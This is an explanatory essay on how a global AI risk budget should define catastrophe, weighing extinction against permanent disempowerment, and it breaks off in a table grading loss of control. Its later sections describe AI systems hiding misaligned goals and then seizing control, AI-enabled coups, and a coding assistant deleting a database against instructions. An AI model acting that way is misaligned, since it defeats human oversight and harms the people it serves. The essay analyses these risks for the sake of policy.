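# Which catastrophe should a global limit on AI risk cover?

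## What a risk budget is and what its definition of catastrophe must settle

A risk budget for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed ceiling on the probability that AI causes a catastrophe within a stated period. The idea responds to warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Researchers and some company leaders fear that such systems could help terrorists acquire biological weapons, or could slip out of human control altogether. Because the harm could reach any country, whoever built the system, the ceiling would apply to the world's AI development as a whole. In symbols:

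P(E within T) ≤ b

E is the bounded event, the catastrophe whose probability the budget limits. T is the period, perhaps one year or the years up to 2050, and b is the ceiling. Under the formula, the chance of E happening at some point during T must not exceed b. E has to be defined before anyone can judge how strict a given b is. One in a thousand per year would be a lax limit on human extinction but an extremely strict one on epidemics that kill fifty people.

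Governments can use temperature readings to track how close the world is to a limit on global warming, but the probability of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, so people have to estimate it from models, test results and judgement.

Loose wording makes the estimates harder to use. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), collects expert warnings in a single passage. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio refers to AI that "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, refers to something going wrong "on the scale of human civilization". A survey of researchers covers "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Each phrase comes with a percentage, but the percentages may not refer to the same event.

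### Where the idea comes from

Space agencies worked under a budget of this form long before anyone proposed one for AI. In 1969 COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, agreed to limit the probability of contaminating a planet with life from Earth to one in a thousand during the "period of biological exploration", for instance 1968 to 1988. It then divided that probability among the spacefaring nations. To check a mission, engineers combined the number of microbes on board with the chances that the microbes would survive sterilization and the flight, reach the surface, escape from the craft and grow there. They could measure or model most of these factors, but estimates of the chance of growth on Mars varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). In 1984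 COSPAR stopped using the probability as its central concept and sorted missions into categories instead. The event, the period and the ceiling had been reasonably clear, but the scheme was undermined because nobody could reliably estimate the chance of growth.

The American standards agency NIST and the British government both recommended in 2023 that companies set limits on acceptable risk from AI, but neither gave much detail on how to do it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) aims to help fill that gap. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a threshold might forbid an AI system from raising the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The idea is modelled on safety regulation in other industries,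 such as the American aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues contrast risk thresholds with compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of computation used to train a system, and with capability thresholds, which depend on what the system can do. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help make decisions, but not as the sole basis for them. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

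These thresholds apply to one company's decision about one system, whereas a risk budget covers everything that all companies do. The difference matters because small risks add up. If twenty releases each carry an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, each may stay under its threshold even though the total risk is about 2%.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) moved closer to a budget in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They describe risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI, and give the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in December 2025 that people would accept a risk of extinction closer to one in 100 million per year, as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported. The physicist Max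 Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he calls the Compton constant. He named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first atomic test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. A limit that suits one of these events, whether damage to infrastructure, extinction or loss of control, may not suit the others.

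The ceiling should be global because restraint by one country alone could raise the global risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI country and a follower. If only the leader's own AI is considered, a ceiling that slows its development lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80% to 97% in one version of the model, and the follower's contribution grows from 13% to 47%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

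No government or treaty body has adopted a risk budget for AI. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Existing rules don't set a numerical limit on risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Company policies also lack a numerical limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer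 a score of 0% for quantified risk tolerance because its policy named a severity (thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but no probability. Treaty proposals have also tended to use something easier to measure than risk. For example, the one in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would subject AI development above a compute threshold to audits and a possible pause.

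### Six choices inside the bounded event

Anyone who defines E must make at least six choices, most of which Koessler and colleagues raise for risk thresholds. These choices determine whether the following hypothetical epidemic would count as E. Suppose that in 2027 a terrorist group uses an AI model to help it alter a virus, which it releases in 2029. By 2031 the disease has killed 600,000 people and cost the world economy a trillion dollars, and then a vaccine ends the epidemic.

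A definition of catastrophe must first settle which kinds of harm count. It could include deaths, injuries, economic losses or the disruption of society. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn them not to neglect the others. If only deaths count, a virus that killed few people but closed borders for two years and brought down several governments would barely count.

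The definition must next set a severity threshold, the amount of harm at which an event starts to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The epidemic causes fewer deaths than that but far greater losses, so it counts only because meeting either threshold is enough. Some American state laws set a far lower threshold, at around fifty people killed or seriously injured.

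The causal test determines when AI contributed enough to a harm for it to count. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, which is met if the harm would not have occurred without the AI model. Suppose the group could have found the same instructions in textbooks and finished a year later. Without the model there would have been no epidemic in 2029, but probably a very similar one in 2030, so the test gives no obvious answer. Koessler and colleagues point out that requiring only causation may also include too many harms, and suggest possibly restricting the definition to direct effects. It would then cover harm by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a natural epidemic that passes the severity threshold only because AI-written rumours put people off the vaccine.

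The definition must also settle how long the time window T is and which events must fall inside it. Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month window would fit the business year but could miss biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. In the example, the group uses the model two years before the virus is released, and the final death toll is not known until two years after the release.

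How strict a ceiling is also depends on the length of T. A steady risk of 1% per year adds up to almost 10% over ten years and about 39% over fifty. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls for a "strict risk budget over our entire future". *What is existential security* reproduces the arithmetic behind this. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be just over 90%. But a long budget is hard to keep to, because a risk that passes without an accident leaves nothing behind, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air after a country emits it. States that reached 2030 unharmed could reasonably ask for a fresh allowance, and if they received one every time, the long-run ceiling would no longer limit the total risk.

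The invented epidemic differs from the worst outcomes because humanity could recover from it. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. The epidemic does not meet that definition, and neither does one that kills a thousand times as many people, provided that the survivors can rebuild. A definition of catastrophe that requires irreversibility therefore excludes enormous disasters. Classifying any event short of extinction would also require a forecast about the survivors' future.

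Finally, the budget can count total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an epidemic this large within ten years is 10% without AI and 12% with it. A 5% ceiling on total risk would be exceeded even without AI, but a ceiling of five percentage points on the risk AI adds would not be, since AI adds only two. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as AI systems acting beyond human control, there is no earlier level to subtract.

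The difficulty is choosing the baseline. It could be a world without AI, the world with today's AI, or the world as it would be if competitors released their next models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers already use inconsistent baselines. If each company compares its new model with what its rivals already offer, each can report that it adds almost no risk while total risk keeps rising. To prevent this, a global budget would need one fixed baseline. It would also need data on how much harm AI adds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the harm from misuse with and without AI, as the number of attacks times the probability of success times the harm per success, and take the difference. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support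 a number.

### Four candidates of different kinds

People who discuss AI catastrophe mostly mean one of four things: human extinction, permanent disempowerment, mass-casualty events including misuse, and global catastrophe short of extinction. These are different kinds of thing rather than points on a single scale of severity. Extinction is an outcome. Disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, is a condition in which people might live for centuries. Misuse, harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI, is a cause, and its results can be of any size. Global catastrophe refers to the size of the harm, whatever its cause. One event can therefore fit several categories. If terrorists used AI to make a virus that killed everyone, that would be both misuse and extinction.

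Some relations between the four follow from logic alone. An event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. If a global catastrophe is any event that kills at least a million people, every extinction is also a global catastrophe, and a forecaster who gives extinction the higher probability over the same period has made a mistake. This holds only if the definition sets no upper limit on severity. If it also requires that humanity be able to recover, it excludes extinction, and either event could be the more likely.

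Disempowerment only partly overlaps with global catastrophe. AI systems could take control with great loss of life or with none, and a definition based on deaths would miss a takeover that killed no one. Taken literally, disempowerment also includes extinction, since dead people can't make decisions, so separate budgets for the two would need wording that distinguishes them.

Adding the probabilities of catastrophes that can occur together overstates the total risk, because it counts the shared cases twice. If there is a 10% chance of an event that kills a million people, a 4% chance of disempowerment, and a 2% chance of both, the chance of at least one is 10 + 4 − 2, or 12%. In the survey of 272 experts, 18 of 24 AI risks each received a probability of catastrophe above 10% for 2025–2030, so those 18 probabilities add up to more than 180%.

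A broader definition of catastrophe also needs a higher limit to stay equally strict. American regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues note that when the regulators merged these into one limit, they set it at 100 in a million.

### Five tests for a definition

Each of the four candidate definitions has to pass the same five tests. The most basic is whether staying within the budget would mean avoiding what people fear. A precise definition can still fail this test, as a count of deaths does when the danger is a loss of control.

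Someone must also be able to estimate the probability well enough to tell whether it is above or below the ceiling. The history of the Mars budget shows how badly such estimation can go. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes a discussion among experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power. Participants cited the scarcity of past incidents and the many uses of general-purpose systems as obstacles. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

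The definition must let people tell whether the catastrophe has happened. Otherwise, states could argue indefinitely over whether a disaster counted, and forecasters would have no way to check their predictions. Even ordinary AI incidents lack a common definition and a shared reporting system. Bengio was still calling for both in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

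The fourth test is whether investigators and modellers can trace the event, or the risk of it, to particular companies and states, because a budget works only if someone has to keep it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the probabilities calculated separately for each country do not add up to the global probability. The countries' shares add up to it only when the model assigns each catastrophe to the country where it starts first.

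The last test is whether states with different values could accept the definition. The OECD's participants stressed that every threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that stating a precise probability can obscure that judgement. Governments may disagree about how to weigh deaths today against the loss of future generations, or about which kinds of power people must never give up. They also want different things from AI. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said each nation should get the chance to develop, try out and adopt AI in its own way, Xinhua reported.

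## Human extinction

Researchers define human extinction in several ways, even though it seems the easiest of the four candidates to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strictest definition, which is that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Under this definition, a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived.

The organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a slightly less strict definition, counting humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, about one in every 1.6 million now alive. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how they brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to estimate the likelihood of global disasters.

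In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) suggests a definition that doesn't mention humans: "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Sentient beings are those that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually in any case, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. A risk budget that covers a few decades doesn't need the word, since any extinction within that period would be premature.

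Surveys sometimes combine extinction with other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Headlines then reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some researchers may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but are disempowered, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the risk of extinction alone.

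### Three hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on some unusual futures.

| Definition | 5,000 survivors who recover | Survivors who die out over 300 years | People who choose digital descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans left | Not extinct | Extinct at the last death | Extinct |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans | Not extinct, but 4,999 would be | Extinct some decades before the last death | Extinct |
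| Premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Not extinct | Extinct at the last death, unless other such life remains | Not extinct, if the descendants are sentient |

A numerical threshold for extinction can be arbitrary. Suppose an engineered virus leaves 4,999 people alive, and two thousand years later their descendants number a billion. The tournament's definition would still count this as extinction because fewer than 5,000 people survived, although nobody at the time would be able to count them. A threshold would make more sense if so small a group were certain to die out, but *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Their chances would also depend on where they were, since 5,000 people on one island could find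 partners more easily than 5,000 living in pairs on six continents.

Slow extinction raises a problem of timing. *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) projects what would happen if births kept falling relative to the number of adults as fast as they have in recent years. Using United Nations data, it projects that about 7,100 people would be alive in 2340, fewer than 1,000 in 2360, and none by 2430. The population would fall below 5,000 at least seventy years before it reached zero. The projection is not about AI, and birth rates need not follow a five-year trend for four centuries, but it shows how long an extinction could take.

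Swanson and Tayman also considered a scenario in which all births stopped in 2024. About 480 million people would still be alive in 2104, and the last would die in 2134. If an AI-designed virus sterilized everyone tomorrow, no extinction would count against a budget that ran to 2100, whether the threshold was zero or 5,000 survivors. The drafters could instead count the moment when extinction becomes unavoidable. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that predicting extinction from lost fertility requires assumptions about biology, the remaining technology and how people might respond. Sterile survivors would have a century to look for a cure. Under this definition, people would have to rely on a forecast to decide whether the catastrophe had already happened.

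RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) notes that if people uploaded their minds to computers, some would see this as a continuation of humanity and others as its end. Greaves argues that humanity's replacement by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special.

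Greaves's wording would leave a large gap in a budget for AI. If AI systems killed every human being and then flourished, the event would not count as long as the systems were sentient, and there is no agreed test for sentience. The strict definition is too broad, because it would count a future in which everyone freely chose to leave biological life behind. A treaty could exempt a succession that people chose, but its drafters would then have to decide whether a majority could choose for those who refused, and whether parents could choose for their children.

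### The argument for a limit on extinction alone

The simplest premise of the argument is that extinction is irreversible. Nobody could learn from it the way engineers and regulators learn from air crashes. This is a good reason to set the limit in advance, but it doesn't single out extinction, because an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia would also be permanent.

Extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated why this matters in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought it was between the two wars (recounted in Schubert, Caviola and Faber, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*,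 2019).

If only deaths counted, Parfit would be wrong that killing the last 1% of people is worse than killing the first 99%. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, a war that killed 99% would kill 8.1 billion people, and killing the rest would add only 82 million. But the remaining 1% could rebuild, and their descendants might be very numerous. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, more than a million times the number who would die in the 99% war.

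For those lives to count as a loss, it must be good to bring happy people into existence. The premise follows most naturally from the total view in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On this view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives:

V = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

Each w is one person's lifetime welfare. Extinction removes every later term, so it is an enormous loss if most of those terms would have been positive.

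Many philosophers reject the total view. "Person-affecting" theories hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist can't be worse off. Greaves says it is less clear what such theories imply about extinction. Theories that give strong priority to reducing suffering are also less likely to imply that extinction is bad, and some writers think an early end to humanity would be an improvement because of what humans do to other animals.

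Some reasons to treat extinction as special don't depend on the total view. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) mentions the loss of human history and heritage on top of the loss of lives. It also observes that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but not in a disaster that kills everyone. Reasons like these make the last 1% of deaths worse than they would be by number alone, but not a million times worse.

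Supporters of a limit on extinction can also argue that extinction has the clearest boundary. The hard cases weaken this claim only a little, since most of them concern slow or distant changes. If a catastrophe killed people within a few years, it would usually be obvious whether anyone was still alive. Deciding whether humanity had lost control of its future would take much more judgement.

Even if all these premises are true, they show only that a budget should include extinction. To justify leaving out other catastrophes, supporters also need to argue that these matter far less or that other rules will deal with them.

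### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction about public opinion. They replaced his three outcomes with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

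In the largest study, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. The control group read the plain version. A second group read about zebras instead of people, and a third read about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. A fourth was reminded that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% and go on to a long future. The last group read that any surviving humanity would enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk.

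| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

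Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues explain the low figures for the plain question by suggesting that people focus on the victims' suffering and overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra results support the first explanation, as do the sterilization results in Britain, although the sterilization effect was not statistically significant in the American sample. Overlooking the long-term consequences can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad after the reminder.

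The description of an excellent future persuaded most people, but nobody knows whether the future would be like that. The figures were high among people devoted to reducing existential risk partly because the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. It is harder to dismiss the finding that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that some people might change their minds if they thought about it longer.

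In a separate study relevant to the premise about population ethics, 78% of 183 Americans said extinction would be bad. But when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to neutral, at 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Objections

Human extinction has no precedent from which to estimate its probability. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. The estimate is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, a record that includes no advanced AI.

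Defenders of an extinction budget can reply that extinction would follow a chain of events, and that people can study the earlier ones. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe from the probability that humanity would survive it. If, for example, the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and humanity would have a 98% chance of surviving it, the chance of extinction by this route is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. If the chance of survival is really 90%, the chance of extinction is 0.5%, five times as high. Experts may be able to study the chance of catastrophe by testing AI systems, but they have almost no evidence for choosing between a 98% and a 90% chance of survival.

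Nobody would be left to record an extinction either. People can still judge whether the world has broken the budget, because that happens when the probability of extinction rises above the ceiling. But they could never check their judgement against events. Anyone alive to check a forecast would find that humanity had survived, whether the forecast had put the risk at 1% or one in a million.

Killing everyone may also be far harder than taking power. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, of which there are more than 12,000. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but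 AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. They also found that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, much more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the Earth uninhabitable. They therefore considered extinction possible but very difficult to cause. The AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

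Researchers disagree about whether AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that makes large-scale changes to the environment for some other purpose, indifferent to whether humans survive. The RAND team also considered only three familiar threats, and an AI more capable than people might find another. Still, an AI could take power without reaching people in every remote village. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which is explicitly speculative, predicts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely.

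If that is right, a limit on extinction risk could allow a much larger risk of AI takeover. If AI had an 8% chance of taking over and one takeover in ten killed everyone, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be 0.8%. The world would then meet a 1% limit on extinction risk while facing an 8% chance of losing control to AI.

The same ceiling would permit the death of billions. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and judges that such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. If AI started that war, the deaths would not count toward the ceiling. Vermeer replies that the precautions that reduce the risk of extinction from AI also reduce less severe harms. This is true of careful development, but not of every precaution. A government could lower the probability of extinction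 by building refuges for a few thousand people, with enough food and equipment to start again. It could then build more dangerous AI and stay under the ceiling, although everyone outside the refuges would be less safe.

Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Scientific American reported complaints that it distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted answering the 2023 survey, said that others were using vague ideas about extinction as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites scholars who make a similar point about catastrophes that marginalized and indigenous peoples already face.

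Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, replied that the different concerns together make a stronger case for being careful. Neither claim settles whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns, which is an empirical question. A limit on extinction risk would not stop a government from banning discriminatory software, though the same small group of officials might have to enforce both rules.

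ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports the worry that such high stakes could be used to justify authoritarian government or pre-emptive military action. A budget could make this worse, because a state might present an attack on a rival's data centers as enforcement of the ceiling. A treaty could forbid such attacks no matter how high the estimated risk, but a government that believed extinction was close might ignore the ban.

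### Extinction and the five tests

An extinction budget would not cover most of what people fear, such as a takeover with survivors or a war that killed five billion people. It would also exclude the loss that seemed larger to most members of the public who answered Schubert and colleagues' plain question.

The probability is also very hard to estimate. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If the ceiling were 3%, the two groups would disagree about whether the risk already exceeded it.

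Of the candidate catastrophes, extinction is the easiest to identify. Under the strict definition, it has not happened if anyone is still alive, so states would have no borderline death toll to dispute.

No one would survive to trace the cause, however, so any responsibility would have to be assigned beforehand, based on risk. In the greenhouse gas scenario, the risk would depend on the company that built the AI, the owners of the chemical plants it took over and the governments that failed to notice the gas. Modellers could divide the risk among them in several ways.

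States with different values could probably agree that a global limit on AI risk should cover human extinction. They wouldn't need to agree on population ethics, because the death of everyone now alive is terrible on almost any view. RAND notes that American law already defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad.

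Governments would find it harder to agree on the ceiling, because one that gives full weight to future generations will want a much lower ceiling than one that counts only the living. Public support for costly measures may also be limited. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the smaller surveys, the median American participant thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median Chinese participant said 40%.

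## Permanent disempowerment

Permanent disempowerment includes the case where AI takes power from people but they survive, which a limit on extinction would not cover. Discussions of permanent disempowerment draw on the philosophical idea of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For an individual, he put severe permanent brain injury and life imprisonment in the same category as a fatal car crash, because the victim can never again live the sort of life they wanted. One of his examples for humanity is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to defeat every uprising. Another is a small group that controls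 the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and gives it goals that reflect only the group's values.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risks into four classes. Humanity could die out early. It could survive but never reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. It could reach maturity but use it so badly that the future permanently holds only a small part of its possible value. Or it could start well and ruin its prospects later. People or their descendants could be alive in every class but extinction. Ord's shorter list of extinction, collapse and dystopia also includes futures with survivors.

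An existential catastrophe can happen without anyone losing power. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. If everyone agreed on a wish that turned out to waste almost everything worthwhile, that would be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody had taken power from anyone. Conversely, if AI rulers gave people splendid lives, people would have lost power without any obvious loss of value. A treaty that limits the risk of existential catastrophe would therefore cover different events from one that limits the risk of disempowerment.

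### How humanity could lose power

The best-known route to permanent disempowerment is a sudden AI takeover. In this scenario, developers build systems whose goals differ from what people intended, and the systems hide this while they are weak, then seize control once they are strong enough to win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that most research on existential risk from AI has addressed either this scenario or deliberate misuse. The paper describes another route, which requires no plot by AI systems and no sudden jump in their abilities.

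Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so people supply most of the work and most of the demand. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages will shrink, and so will the consumer spending that companies respond to when they decide what to produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as states funded by oil already depend less on their people. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do, but that limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves.

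Attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody is poor, but everyone now depends on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. A country could refuse to automate, but it might then fall behind countries that automate.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result "relative" disempowerment. People may be richer than ever, but they have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative kind an enormous loss of human potential.

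Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this one, society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, although people have often steered or resisted new technologies. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could set off mass movements and conflict before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion, and states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Neither side has evidence about how people would respond to AI that can do nearly every job. Resistance could also lead to a war that is itself a catastrophe.

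Power could also pass to a small group of people who use AI to stage a coup, which would be a form of misuse as well as disempowerment. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, but AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that need. Leaders of a government or an AI company might openly build systems loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

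To disempower humanity, a group that seized power in one country would have to extend its power across the world and keep it. This route might also combine with the others. A state that has gradually automated its army is easier to capture, and a dictator who relies on AI systems to stay in power could later lose control of them.

### A catastrophe without a date

The formula for a risk budget treats the catastrophe as an event that either happens within the period or does not. A sudden takeover or a coup fits this well. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such dangers "decisive" and cites Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". "Accumulative" risk, by contrast, comes from smaller harms that together pass a critical point, though none would threaten humanity alone. In Jedlička's summary of the scenario, AI systems manipulate people, weaken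 digital and biological security, enable surveillance, disrupt the economy and infringe rights, until the combined strain causes an irreversible collapse.

Gradual disempowerment is accumulative too, but it can happen without a collapse. The economy might grow the whole time, which makes the loss hard to date. Suppose AI systems make 20% of society's important decisions on their own in 2035, 60% in 2050 and 95% in 2065. If disempowerment begins at 95%, a budget that runs to 2050 does not cover it, even if companies and governments took all the decisive steps before then. Bostrom raised a similar problem in 2002, when he noted that near-term choices could commit civilization to a slow decline.

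Drafters could instead count the catastrophe as happening when people can no longer recover their influence. Identifying that moment would take a forecast, as it would for a virus that sterilized everyone. A budget covering a very long period would avoid some of this problem, but it would require estimates for a century that nobody can foresee.

### Grades of lost control

Other researchers have tried to grade the loss of control over AI systems instead of looking for one dividing line. "Loss of control" is a broader term than "permanent disempowerment", because people can briefly lose control of a single AI model without losing any power over their future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that official definitions differ. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read broadly,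 that covers a coding assistant that deleted a company's database against instructions. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the deleted database.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then rated each one by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which produced three grades.

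| Grade | What it covers | Estimated cost | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two grades | 8 |
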